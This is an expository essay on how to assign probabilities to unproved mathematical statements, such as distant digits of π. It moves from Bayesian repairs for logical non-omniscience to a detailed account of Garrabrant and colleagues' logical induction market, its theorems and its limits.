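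Conditionalization gives a definite answer, but that answer depends entirely on the starting table. If the top row were 0.10 and 0.20 and the bottom row 0.30 and 0.40, the credence in h would again start at 0.30, but learning L would lower it to 0.25. Both tables satisfy Garber's condition. Garber has therefore shown how a calculation *can* support a theory, but we still need a reason to prefer the table in which it does. Howson goes further in *Putting on the Garber Style?*. He argues that Garber's solution and its successors have serious internal difficulties and can't solve the problem of old evidence, and that ordinary Bayesian theory has a straightforward answer.

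The method fits how mathematicians talk about evidence. *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) describes a mathematician's beliefs as a network of confidences, in which proving a consequence of a conjecture raises confidence in the conjecture. Suppose a mathematician has a credence of 0.5 in a conjecture and thinks a special case would have an 80% chance of being true even if the conjecture were false. The credence in the special case is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Proving it raises the credence in the conjecture to 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56. In the standard theory, the special case would have had probability 1 all along, so proving it would not have changed the credence in the conjecture. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that such updating is broadly Bayesian, though the paper treats the exact mechanism as an open question.

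Garber's reasoner is still superhuman in one respect, because coherence requires certainty about every tautology in the local language. With 100 units, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ ways to mark them true or false, and a tautology may be too long for anyone to recognise. In other respects the reasoner knows too little. The calculator accepts a credence of 0.9 in both "the millionth decimal is 7" and "the millionth decimal is even" unless someone enters the fact that 7 is odd.

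### Gaifman: fewer automatic equivalences

In standard probability theory, statements that are true in exactly the same states are the same proposition. "8,051 is prime" and "0 = 1" are both false in every state, so both have probability 0. Haim Gaifman (2004) restricts the rules of inference so that equivalent statements aren't automatically treated as the same proposition. The reasoner works with a *local algebra*, a limited collection of statements and the logical relations that the restricted rules can establish among them. The usual axioms apply inside the algebra. "8,051 is prime" can then have a probability of 0.42 while "0 = 1" has a probability of 0, until the reasoner finds the factors of 8,051.

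This is more flexible than Garber's method, which keeps all the logic of "and", "or" and "not". But Seidenfeld and colleagues doubt that any fixed set of weakened rules will match an actual person's limits. People see at once that 8,051 is not divisible by 2, but most miss the equation 8,051 = 90² − 7², which takes one line to check. A rule that allows short arguments but not long ones would imply that they notice the equation too.

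Seidenfeld and colleagues also object that none of these repairs includes a theory of decision. Savage's bettor wants to know whether to bet now or compute the digit first, and he can't determine that from a coherent credence of one tenth.

### Worlds where the arithmetic is wrong

Another repair adds impossible worlds to the possible ones. For a bettor who doesn't know the sixth decimal digit of π, we include a world where it is 0, another where it is 1, and so on up to 9. Nine of these worlds are impossible, but the bettor spreads credence over all ten, and thinking consists of ruling some of them out.

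This works only if we leave out most impossible worlds. Someone who can't exclude a world where it is raining and not raining can't reason at all. Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, quotes a letter in which David Lewis said that he found himself reasoning about "subtly impossible situations" but rejecting blatantly impossible ones, and admitted that he didn't understand the distinction. Bjerring makes it precise by imagining a moderately competent reasoner who never misses anything that follows from their knowledge in a single step of logic. A world is blatantly impossible if that reasoner can rule it out. A good model of such a person would include subtly impossible worlds but no blatantly impossible ones.

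Bjerring proves that there is no such model if every world is complete, meaning that each statement is either true or false there. We can see why from a world where 8,051 is prime. Consider four equations:

- 90² = 8,100
- 7² = 49
- 8,100 − 49 = 8,051
- 90² − 7² = 83 × 97

If all four are true in that world, 8,051 is both prime and the product of 83 and 97, which is a blatant contradiction. If one of them, such as the subtraction, is false there, the world contains a mistake anyone can spot. Bjerring's proof shows the same for the logic of "not" and "if". A complete world that makes a provable statement false must violate some single step in that statement's proof. Leaving out the blatantly impossible worlds therefore leaves out all the impossible ones, and the reasoner is omniscient again.

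Credences soften this result a little, because a reasoner can give blatantly impossible worlds a very small weight. But a credence of 0.42 in "8,051 is prime" gives a total weight of 0.42 to worlds in which at least one of the four equations is false or the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The reasoner must therefore have a doubt of at least 0.084 about one of these five steps, and nobody doubts 8,100 − 49 = 8,051 that much. The millionth decimal of π is easier to accommodate because calculating it takes at least a million steps. A credence of only 0.1 in the true value can then come from an average doubt of less than one in a million per step. Impossible worlds therefore explain uncertainty about long calculations better than uncertainty about short proofs that nobody has noticed.

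Bjerring's theorem also allows partial worlds, where some statements are neither true nor false. A world could then contain "8,051 is prime" and give the subtraction no truth value. But if worlds where a statement has no truth value have any weight, the probabilities of the statement and its denial add up to less than 1, which breaks one of the ordinary rules.

*Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella 2007) compares impossible worlds with other ways of modelling limited reasoners, such as listing what the reasoner believes or specifying an algorithm that computes what the reasoner knows. All the approaches it examines can describe the same states of mind in some settings, but not in others, especially when probability is involved. So the choice of approach can matter for a theory of credence even if it may be harmless in a theory of knowledge.

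Recent work in logic still looks for intermediate reasoners. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) describes the task as balancing idealization against the logical abilities of the people in the model, and extends the problem from knowledge to ignorance. *Intuitionistic Common Knowledge* (2026) sets out a logic of belief for mathematicians who can make mistakes, such as accepting a flawed proof of a false theorem. But it assumes that anyone who knows one statement, and knows that it implies another, also knows the other. These mathematicians therefore can't overlook the consequence of things they know, whereas most people do with 8,051. Both papers are about whether a person knows or believes something, and neither provides a way to work out what a bettor should pay for a ticket.

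### Measuring incoherence instead of forbidding it

Seidenfeld and colleagues accept that a credence of one tenth in a mathematical truth is incoherent, but they object to treating all incoherence as equally bad. Suppose exactly one of three equally likely outcomes must occur, and a person sells a ticket on each that pays a dollar if that outcome occurs. If the person rounds each probability to 0.33 and sets prices to match, a gambler can buy all three tickets for 99 cents and be sure of a dollar. Rounding to ten decimal places reduces the seller's sure loss from one cent to a hundred-millionth of a cent. Both sets of prices are incoherent, but hardly anyone would worry about the second.

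They therefore divide the gambler's guaranteed gain by a measure of the size of the bets, which they call an *escrow*. The choice of escrow matters for mathematical statements. If the escrow is the most the bookie could lose, every wrong price for a constant has the same rate of incoherence. A bookie who sells "the sixth decimal is 2" for 10 cents is sure to lose 90 cents and could lose at most 90 cents, so the rate is 1. At 99.9 cents, the sure loss and the largest loss are both a tenth of a cent, and the rate is still 1. Seidenfeld and colleagues prefer a neutral escrow here, the stake |α|. If a quantity has the constant value c and the bookie's price is P, the degree of incoherence is then

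|c − P|.

| Ticket | True value c | Price P | Degree of incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays $1 if the sixth decimal of π is 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Pays $1 if the sixth decimal of π is 7 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pays the sixth decimal of π in dollars | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Pays $1 if 8,051 is prime, priced from its size | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| The same, after ruling out 2, 3 and 5 as factors | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
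| The same, after finding 83 × 97 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The proposal also includes advice for people whose prices are already incoherent. Suppose a bookie's prices for the three horses in a race are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 0.9 rather than 1. Someone wants to bet on the third horse against the first, with the bet called off if the second wins. The bookie can calculate as if the prices were coherent and charge 0.2 ÷ (0.4 + 0.2), or one third. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that this doesn't increase the bookie's rate of guaranteed loss, so Bayesian calculation is still sensible for someone who starts with incoherent prices.

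Calculation can also reduce the incoherence. Seidenfeld and colleagues use the experiment in which the Stooge scatters random points over a circle to estimate 2/π. Their measure allows the statistician to know from the start that the probability of a hit is 2/π and still spread credence evenly from 0 to 1, which is incoherent. The average of that spread is 0.5, which is 0.137 away from the true value of 0.6366. After 6,380 hits in 10,000 tries, the average is 0.6380, and the incoherence has fallen to about 0.001. They prove that under fairly general conditions it almost surely shrinks to zero as the data accumulate. Finding the sixth decimal of π this way takes a great deal of data, however, and they imagine 10¹⁶ points, enough to give "the sixth decimal is 2" a credence above 0.999.

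The proof requires repeated random observations with known probabilities, which most mathematical reasoning doesn't involve. For 8,051, ruling out 2, 3 and 5 as factors was sensible but raised the degree of incoherence from 0.11 to 0.42. For a true-or-false statement, the degree of incoherence, |c − P|, is the distance between the truth value c and the credence P. A reasoner can't use this measure to avoid such steps, because calculating it requires knowing c, and anyone who knows c can simply set P equal to it.

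The degree of incoherence is therefore a poor guide to whether a credence is justified. Someone who becomes certain on a whim that the sixth decimal is 2 has a degree of incoherence of 0, while a careful person who gives it a probability of one tenth has 0.9. We would still want the careful person's advice about the seventh decimal.

Seidenfeld and colleagues also allow the bookie to quote separate prices for buying and selling, and to refuse bets in between, but this doesn't remove the difficulty. A bookie who will buy "the sixth decimal is 2" at 5 cents and sell it at 15 cents still loses 85 cents on each ticket sold. A bookie who doesn't know the digit can avoid the risk of loss only by buying at nothing and selling at a dollar, which amounts to not betting.

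### Does a false statement make a bet priceless?

All these repairs let a person give positive credence to a mathematical falsehood. The argument in the LessWrong entry was meant to show that this is disastrous. It made a bet on the googolth digit of π seem worth half a billion dollars.

The mistake lies in how the argument uses "implies". Suppose the digit is in fact odd. In classical logic, "if the digit is even, I win a billion dollars" means only that the digit is not even or I win a billion dollars. That is true, because the digit is odd. The bettor, who doesn't know this, has a credence of about one half in the "if" statement, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the digit is odd. To value a bet, the bettor needs something else, the probability of winning a billion *given* that the digit is even:

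P(billion given even) = P(billion and even) ÷ P(even).

This is practically zero for a bettor who sees no connection between the digit and a billion dollars, but a bet that pays a dollar on "even" is still worth about 50 cents.

The same reasoning would make bets on coins absurd. If a coin already lies heads up in a closed box, "if it is tails, I win a billion dollars" is true in the classical sense too. Nobody concludes from this that a bet on tails is worth half a billion dollars. Since a mathematical falsehood implies everything, it also implies that the bettor loses a billion dollars, which would be an equally good reason to refuse the bet.

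The argument needs a bettor who has worked out all the consequences of arithmetic and still gives "even" a credence of one half, and such a bettor can't exist. A defender can reply that the digit's "if" statement is provable and the coin's isn't, so somebody who believed every consequence of the axioms would be certain of the digit's statement. But that person would also know that the digit is odd, so they would give "even" a credence of 0 and multiply the billion by 0.

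Conditional probability poses a harder problem, which remains even without the billion dollars. To find the probability that a second coin landed heads given that the first landed tails, we can consider the possible worlds where the first landed tails. But if the googolth digit is odd, there are no possible worlds where it is even, so this method can't give us the probability of another mathematical statement given that the digit is even. Garber's local language gives a number, but only because we put it in the starting table.

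### Why a physical account can't borrow these repairs

The standard theory of credence gives mathematical statements a probability of 0 or 1 because it describes a reasoner who has already finished every calculation. A theory of credence can instead describe a more limited reasoner, since people do have beliefs about digits they haven't computed. Physical accounts also give 0 or 1, but they don't involve a reasoner, so we can't modify them in the same way.

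Wu's definition gives no share of the ball of universes around the actual one to impossible universes, such as those where the millionth decimal of π is even. No rearrangement of particles leads from our universe to one of these, so they have no distance from ours. If we gave them half the ball because we don't know whether the digit is even, their share would depend on who has looked up the digit, and a physical probability can't depend on that.

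## Logical induction: probabilities for statements not yet proved

Long before anyone tried to model reasoners with limited time, logicians assigned probabilities to mathematical statements by spreading probability over complete theories, much as Wu spreads it over universes. This method gives every theorem a probability of 1, so it doesn't help with digits that nobody has computed. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues replaced it with a simulated market in which computer programs bet on statements before a theorem prover proves or disproves them.

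### Distributions over complete theories

A *complete theory* contains, for every statement in its language, either the statement or its denial. Kurt Gödel showed that the usual axioms of arithmetic don't settle every statement, but we can extend them to a complete theory in many ways. In 1964 Haim Gaifman connected these extensions with probability. As Yuan presents the result, if we assign probabilities that obey the usual rules and give the axioms a probability of 1, then each statement's probability is the probability that it is true in a randomly chosen *model*, a structure in which all the axioms hold. The statements true in a model form a complete theory, so choosing a model at random also chooses a complete theory at random.

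Such a distribution can express uncertainty about statements that the axioms leave open. For example, the axioms of arithmetic can't prove their own consistency (unless they are inconsistent). Someone who accepts the axioms might still give their consistency a probability of 0.9. If they later become convinced that the axioms are consistent, they can discard the theories that contain the negation of that statement and rescale the probabilities of the rest, as they would with ordinary evidence.

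But the distribution can't express uncertainty about a digit, because every complete theory that extends the axioms contains the true statement about it.

Abram Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) defines a distribution of this kind. Demski's method builds a theory by endlessly choosing sentences at random, with short sentences more likely than long ones, and skipping any that contradict the earlier choices. The probability of a statement is the probability that it ends up in the theory. Nobody can carry out the method exactly, because no program can always tell whether a sentence contradicts the earlier ones. But a program can approximate the result by rejecting sentences only once it finds a contradiction. Its estimate for each statement approaches the right value as it keeps running.

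Until then, the estimate for a digit can lie between 0 and 1, but it may be poor because Demski's distribution doesn't learn from frequencies. *Results from MIRI's December Workshop*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example. Suppose we learn that a property Q holds for exactly 90% of the numbers from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰, and we use a complicated formula to pick a number n in that range. We would expect "n has property Q" to get a probability of about 0.9, but Demski's distribution gives it about 0.5. The sentence and its denial have nearly the same length, so the random process is about equally likely to choose either one first, and the 90% figure rules out neither. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a series of forum posts, describes a later version that samples computer programs instead of sentences.

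Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, wanted a distribution that could learn general laws from examples. Let A be the statement that every whole number has some property, and let Bₙ be the statement that the first n whole numbers have it. Since A implies Bₙ,

P(A given Bₙ) = P(A) ÷ P(Bₙ).

Suppose A has a probability of 0.2. If the first hundred cases have a joint probability of 0.4, confirming them raises the probability of A to 0.5. If the first million have a joint probability of 0.21, confirming them raises it to 0.95. As n grows, the updated probability of A approaches 1 exactly when P(A) is above 0 and P(Bₙ) falls towards P(A). Gaifman had proposed requiring that P(Bₙ) approach P(A). Hutter and colleagues prove that some distributions meet this requirement and also give every general law a positive starting probability, except for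 certain laws that hold only in unusual models.

Gaifman's requirement makes the probabilities even harder to compute. Suppose the axioms of arithmetic have a probability of 1, and a general law A is true but has no proof. If we can check each case by calculation, each case is a theorem and has a probability of 1. So P(Bₙ) is 1 for every n, and by Gaifman's requirement P(A) must also be 1. Repeating the argument for more complex statements gives every truth of arithmetic a probability of 1, including those that the axioms leave open. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Sawin and Demski (2013) with proving that no program can approach these values for every statement.

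Being right eventually is easy, however. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a program could give every statement a probability of 0 and change it to 1 when a proof appears. It would end up with the right value for every theorem but be useless to anyone who had to bet before the proof. They therefore looked for a method that gives reasonable probabilities early.

### A market in mathematical statements

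The method runs in numbered steps called days. Each day a theorem prover releases a finite list of proved statements, including everything it released before. For example, the list for day n could contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. "The millionth decimal of π is odd" would appear only on a very late day, because its proof must include a long calculation.

Each day also has a list of prices from 0 to 1. A share in a statement is worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the market's probability for the statement. So a price of 0.1 for "digit n is 7" means anyone can buy or sell a share in that statement for 10 cents.

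A *trader* is a rule that sets how many shares to buy or sell each day, given the prices so far. A trader is *efficient* if some program can work out its rule for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. A program that takes n² steps, for example, takes 10,000 steps for day 100 and a million for day 1,000. The rule must also respond continuously to prices, so a tiny change in a price can't cause a sudden jump in the number of shares traded.

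We value a trader's shares in each possible *world*, because many of the statements are still open and we can't yet use their true values. A world marks every statement true or false in a way that agrees with the statements proved so far and with the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Many of these worlds are mathematically impossible. For example, a world in which 8,051 is prime remains until the proved statements exclude it.

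Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate a day's trading with three statements:

| Statement | Price | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | $0.90 | Buy 4 shares |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2 | $0.05 | Sell 3 shares |
| Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture) | $0.98 | Sell 1 share |

The trader pays $3.60 and receives $1.13, so the orders cost a net $2.47. Once the theorem prover has released "1 + 1 = 2", the four shares are worth $4 in every remaining world. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the trader owes $1 on the share it sold and makes $0.53; if the conjecture is false, it makes $1.53.

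A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible profits are not, counting every day and every world that remains on that day. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the theorem prover releases the statement on day 10, the trader could have lost at most $4.50 before that day. From then on it gains 50 cents a day without risk, so it exploits the market.

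A market meets the *logical induction criterion* if no efficient trader can exploit it, meaning that no such trader can keep taking money from it without risking unlimited losses. Garrabrant and colleagues call a market that meets the criterion a *logical inductor*. It may still lose money on many bets. De Finetti's rule was stricter, because a bookie failed it if his prices allowed a single sure loss, even if no gambler knew enough to cause that loss.

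A trader can profit without assessing whether any statement is true. Like the gambler in de Finetti's game, it can sell one share in each of a digit's ten possible values whenever their prices total more than a dollar. Another trader might compare the price of a statement with the price of its double denial, then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. Garrabrant and colleagues think this is one reason the method works, since each trader can correct one small inconsistency without accounting for the rest of mathematics.

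### Finding prices that no trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any theorem prover, some program meets the criterion. Their proof gives an algorithm that sets the prices.

**Listing the traders.** The algorithm lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit, such as n² + 5, because it can't tell whether a program will always finish in time. A program that doesn't produce valid orders within its limit on a given day makes no trades that day. The resulting list contains only efficient traders and includes each one at least once. The trader in position k begins trading on day k, so the algorithm has to run only finitely many traders each day.

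**Capping their losses.** The algorithm copies each trader once for every whole-dollar budget. It scales down a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than the copy has left in some remaining world. Suppose a copy with a budget of $10 has already lost $4 in some world, and its new orders could lose another $12 there. The algorithm halves all the orders so that the copy can lose only the remaining $6. Profits add to what a copy can risk, so successful traders can place larger orders.

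**Combining them.** The algorithm adds up all these orders, giving the copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars a weight of 2^(−k−b). The combined trader can lose at most two dollars, because the weighted budgets add up to

(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) × (1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/8 + …) = 1 × 2 = 2.

Most copies have tiny weights. For example, trader 20 with a budget of $10 has a weight of about one billionth. But a billionth of an unlimited profit is still unlimited, and the other copies can lose no more than two dollars in total. So if any efficient trader exploits the market, the combined trader does too.

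**Setting the prices.** The algorithm now needs prices at which the combined trader can gain hardly anything. The difficulty is that the orders depend on the prices, and the prices have to take account of the orders. To find suitable prices, we can begin with any list and adjust each price by the formula

new price = old price + number of shares ordered at the old prices,

setting the result to 0 if it falls below 0, and to 1 if it rises above 1. (A sale counts as a negative number of shares.) It is odd to add shares to prices, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge, but the formula has a useful property. If it leaves every price unchanged, then for each statement one of three things is true: the combined trader orders no shares, it buys at a price of 1, or it sells at a price of 0. Nobody can profit from paying a dollar for something worth at most a dollar, or from giving away something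 that may turn out to be worth a dollar. At these prices the combined trader therefore can't gain in any world.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. If the combined trader deals in m statements on a given day, we can treat each list of m prices between 0 and 1 as a point in an m-dimensional cube. By the theorem, any continuous rule for moving points within the cube leaves at least one point where it was. The method requires the traders' orders to be continuous because this makes the adjustment rule continuous.

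A simple case shows why traders have to be continuous. Let X be the sentence "the price of X today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, X is true and a share is worth a dollar. If the price is 50 cents or more, X is false and a share is worth nothing. A trader that buys below 50 cents and sells otherwise would profit at any price. A continuous trader has to shift gradually from buying to selling as the price rises, so at some price it does neither. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for a list of such sentences, one for each day, the prices approach 50 cents.

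The exact prices may not be fractions, so on day n the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world. That limit is 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and at most a dollar in total. So the combined trader can't exploit the market, and neither can any efficient trader.

A market with two traders who bet on whether distant digits are 7 shows how prices can come to reflect experience. At a price of p, one trader orders 3 × (0.1 − p) shares and the other orders 0.5 − p. Their orders add up to 0.8 − 4p, which is zero at p = 0.2, where the first trader sells 0.3 of a share to the second. The second trader pays 6 cents per digit and, if a tenth of the digits turn out to be 7, gets back 3 cents on average. With a budget of a dollar, the second trader would then run out of money after about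 33 digits, leaving the first to set the price at 0.1.

### A trade on the digits of π

Suppose a tenth of the digits in a long list are 7, no trader can compute the digits in time, and the market keeps pricing "digit n is 7" at 0.07. A trader who buys one share on each of 1,000 digits pays $70. About 100 of the shares pay a dollar each, for a profit of about $30. If the price were 0.13, the trader could sell the shares for $130 and owe about $100. Either way the profit grows with the number of digits, so the price has to move towards 0.1.

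To exploit the market, the trader must also limit its losses. If it bought all 1,000 shares before the theorem prover settled any digits, it could lose $70 in some worlds. If it then bought 10,000 more, it could lose another $700, and if it kept buying this way, its possible losses would have no limit. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by having the trader hold at most one undecided share in total, so it waits for the theorem prover to settle that digit before buying another share.

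The first fifty decimals of π show how such a balance might develop if we pretend that nobody can compute them in advance. The decimals in positions 13, 29, 39 and 47 are 7s. A trader who buys one share at a time for 7 cents loses 84 cents on the first twelve, and is 9 cents ahead after the thirteenth. Its balance is lowest after the 28th, when it has spent $1.96 and received $1. After all fifty it has spent $3.50 and received $4. Fifty digits are too few to prove anything about the long run, but there is no limit on how long the trader can wait.

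The trader needs more than an overall share of one tenth, because it doesn't buy every digit on the list. It skips those that come up while it is waiting, and it also skips any whose price is too high. If 7s happened to be rare among the digits it bought, it would lose money. The theorem therefore requires the list to be *pseudorandom*, which means that 7s make up a tenth of the digits in every endless selection that an efficient rule could make from the list and the market's prices. (The precise definition also allows a rule to include part of a digit, in the way that a trader can buy part of a share.)

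The choice of digits also matters. If the market has to price the nth decimal of π on day n, an efficient trader has time to calculate it first. The prices of the ten possible values would then approach 0 or 1 by that day instead of staying near one tenth. Garrabrant and colleagues instead use positions that grow extremely fast, given by the Ackermann function. By its usual definition, the list begins with the 3rd, 7th and 61st decimals, and the next position is too large for anyone to write out in full. But each statement on the list is short, because it can give the position by a formula, and in principle the theorem prover will eventually settle every one.

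Nobody has proved that these digits of π are pseudorandom in the required sense. Even a proof that π is normal would not be enough, because normality concerns all the digits in their usual order, and the Ackermann positions are a vanishingly small fraction of them. If some efficient rule could pick out positions with more 7s than usual, the market's prices would have to reflect it. So we can say only that a logical inductor's prices approach one tenth if the digits are as hard to predict as they seem.

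### What a logical inductor's prices are sure to do

The result about pseudorandom digits is one of many theorems about logical inductors. These theorems apply to every market that meets the criterion, not just the one the algorithm produces. Most of the proofs show that if the prices violated the theorem, some efficient trader could exploit them.

**Convergence.** The price of every statement approaches a limit. Suppose a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60. A trader could buy one share each time the price was low and sell it when the price was high, making at least 20 cents each time. It would never hold more than one share, so its losses would be limited while its profits grew without limit.

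**Coherence in the limit.** The limiting prices obey the ordinary rules of probability. A provable statement has a limiting price of 1, a disprovable one has a limiting price of 0, and if two statements exclude each other, the price of "one or the other" approaches the sum of their prices. These limits form a distribution over complete theories, as Gaifman described. On any particular day, however, a logical inductor's prices need not treat every theorem as certain.

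If the axioms neither prove nor disprove a statement, its limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes this as useful for later learning, because it leaves room to add the statement as a new assumption. The proof uses a trader with a single dollar. It spends up to 50 cents on one share when the price falls below 50 cents, up to 25 cents on another when the price falls below 25 cents, and so on. If the limiting price were 0, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares for at most a dollar. Since the theorem prover never disproves the statement, there would always be a world where each of those shares was worth a dollar.

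So a logical inductor can't meet Gaifman's requirement about general laws. If every case of a law is provable but the law itself isn't, the probability it assigns to the law stays below 1 however many cases the theorem prover confirms. Garrabrant and colleagues accept this because no computable method can both meet Gaifman's requirement and be coherent in the limit.

**Learning provable patterns early.** Suppose an efficient program lists infinitely many statements, all of them theorems. Then the price of the nth statement on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proofs take far longer to find. For example, the theorem prover might need one day for the first statement, ten for the second and a hundred for the third, but from some day on, the market would still price each new statement close to 1 on the day it comes up. If the statements are all disprovable, the price approaches 0.

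Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the relationship between the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan produced many results without proofs, and after Hardy had verified enough of them, he had reason to trust the next one before checking it. An efficient program must be able to write the list, so it can't be a list of true statements that someone picked out by first doing all the hard calculations.

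The same is true of relations between statements. Suppose we make ten lists of statements about the digits at the Ackermann positions, one list for each possible value of a digit. Exactly one of the ten statements about each digit is true, so the sum of their prices on the corresponding day approaches $1. A logical inductor may price each statement at 12 cents early on, but it can't do so forever. It can keep pricing each at 10 cents as long as the digits remain hard to predict. This is close to what the repairs to ordinary credence were meant to achieve, though it holds only in the long run.

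In the discussion of Yuan's essay, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, applied this kind of reasoning to analogies. Suppose a program writes two lists of hard statements about different kinds of mathematical object, and the corresponding statements are usually both true or both false. The prices on one list will eventually follow those on the other, except where traders can identify the pairs that differ. Mike Shulman, another participant, doubted that many of the analogies mathematicians use could be written as two matching lists.

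**Calibration.** Suppose an efficient program generates an endless list of statements, each of which the theorem prover will eventually prove or disprove, and the market prices infinitely many of them at about 80 cents when they come up. If the share of true statements among those priced at about 80 cents approaches a limit, that limit is about 80%.

The share of true statements may have no limit. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list in which the first statement is true if one distant digit of π is even, the next 10 all depend in the same way on a second digit, the next 100 on a third, and so on. If nobody can predict the digits, the right price for each statement is one half. Suppose the digits alternate between even and odd, starting with even. After 111 statements, 101 are true, or 91%. After 1,111 statements, still only 101 are true, or 9%. The share keeps swinging because each group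 is ten times larger than the one before, as with the lengthening runs of digits in Franel's logarithm tables. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the share repeatedly comes back close to the price. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the market will still price each statement correctly under a weaker form of pseudorandomness, which concerns only selections spaced far enough apart.

Good calibration is also compatible with bad reasoning. Someone who knows which four of five statements are true could still give all five a probability of 0.8 and be perfectly calibrated. A related theorem rules this out when an efficient rule can tell the true statements from the false ones. For any efficient selection of statements, there is no lasting gap between the average probability a logical inductor assigns and the share that are true. If that share never settles, the theorem again guarantees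 only that the gap keeps returning to nearly zero.

**Pseudorandom frequencies.** If an efficient program lists statements that the theorem prover will eventually settle, and the list is pseudorandom with frequency p, then the price of the nth statement on day n approaches p. For the digits of π, p is one tenth. For the property Q from the MIRI workshop, it would be nine tenths, given a long enough list of numbers on which nobody could predict the exceptions. This corrects the fault in Demski's distribution, but it requires an actual list of similar statements and results for some of them, so that traders can profit from the pattern.

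### From one tenth to 0 or 1

Suppose the digits on the Ackermann list are pseudorandom and the market has already learned to treat them that way. When the statement "this digit is 7" comes up for a digit far along the list, its price is close to 0.1, and so are the prices of the statements for the other nine values.

The price can change before the calculation is finished. For example, if the theorem prover proves that the digit is odd, the prices of the five even values must fall towards 0, and the prices of the five odd values should add up to about 1. If traders have no information that favours one odd value over another, each odd value will be priced at about 0.2.

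Eventually the theorem prover releases the digit itself. If it is 7, the price of "this digit is 7" approaches 1. If the price stayed at 0.9, a trader could buy a share every day for 90 cents and make a sure 10 cents on each. If the digit is 3, the price of "this digit is 7" approaches 0, since otherwise a trader could profit by selling worthless shares every day. The statement "the millionth decimal of π is even" is false, so its price must approach 0 in every logical inductor, whatever it was on the first day.

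These changes shouldn't be predictable in advance. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for long lists of statements, today's price approaches the average price that the market expects on a chosen later day. If the digit will be known by then, the market expects a price close to 1 with a probability of one tenth and a price close to 0 with a probability of nine tenths. The average is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1,

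which is the price today. A market that expected the average to be higher would already have raised the price.

None of this requires physical chance. The theorem prover and the traders follow fixed rules, and the algorithm finds its prices by an ordinary search, so running it twice with the same theorem prover and the same list of traders would produce the same prices every day. A formula gives the positions of the digits, so no roulette wheel or nervous system picks them. In Wu's terms, the digit is the same in every universe near ours, and so is the price the algorithm would give it on day n if the computer made no mistakes. The price is 0.1 because of the results for earlier digits and because no efficient trader finds a better way to predict the next one.

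The price also depends on things that should not affect a physical probability. A faster theorem prover would settle the digit earlier. A different ordering of the traders would give them different weights, so two logical inductors can price the same digit differently on the same day, though both must eventually reach the same answer. Tracing a particular price back to reasons is also hard, and Garrabrant and colleagues concede in their 2017 paper that the way the algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent". The theorems about early learning concern endless lists, so they don't guarantee that the price of any one digit was close to a tenth on a given day before the proof appeared.

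## What logical induction leaves undone, and other methods

A logical inductor's prices can be very wrong on some days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after we change its prices on finitely many days. We could set every price to 0 on the 23rd day, including the price of "1 + 1 = 2". Traders could make a lot of money that day, but the amount would be finite, and the criterion rules out only unlimited profits.

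### How long a price can stay wrong

No program can compute how long we must wait for the prices to become reliable. Suppose that, for any theorem and any margin, a program could compute a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of a dollar. We could then find out whether any statement S is provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof of S and the other for a day on which the price of S is lower than the program allows for a theorem. If S is provable, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its limiting price is below a dollar, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide provability for every statement of arithmetic, so the supposed program can't exist.

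In the online discussion of *Some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, one participant concluded that nobody could run a logical inductor long enough to trust its probabilities. Others replied that we can limit how many mistakes the inductor makes, even if we can't say when it will make them.

The algorithm's own proof contains such a limit. The combined trader can gain at most one dollar and lose at most two, so the copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars, whose weight is 2^(−k−b), can gain at most

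3 × 2^(k+b) dollars.

Suppose the market keeps pricing "this digit is 7" at 7 cents, and a trader with a $1 budget makes an average of 3 cents on each digit it buys. If the trader is 20th on the list of traders, it can gain at most about $6.3 million, so the market could misprice about 210 million digits. If it is 100th, the limit rises to about 2.5 × 10³² digits. The mispricing could last for a far larger number of days, because the trader has to wait for the theorem prover between purchases.

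Early prices therefore depend heavily on the order in which we list the traders. We could put short programs first, on the grounds that simple patterns are more likely to be useful. But a program's length depends on the programming language, and a participant in the same discussion didn't know whether different languages would produce similar markets.

No single limit can cover all traders, because a trader may have a hard-to-compute fact built into it. Suppose a million different six-digit blocks could appear at some distant position, and the market prices each one at a millionth of a dollar. A trader that contains the right block can multiply its money by a million in one bet, even if the market's prices were reasonable.

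The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Each day it checks its prices against every remaining world, and each extra statement can double the number of worlds. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" and say they don't intend logical inductors for practical use. They leave open whether a small version, with simple traders and approximate prices, would work well in a limited field.

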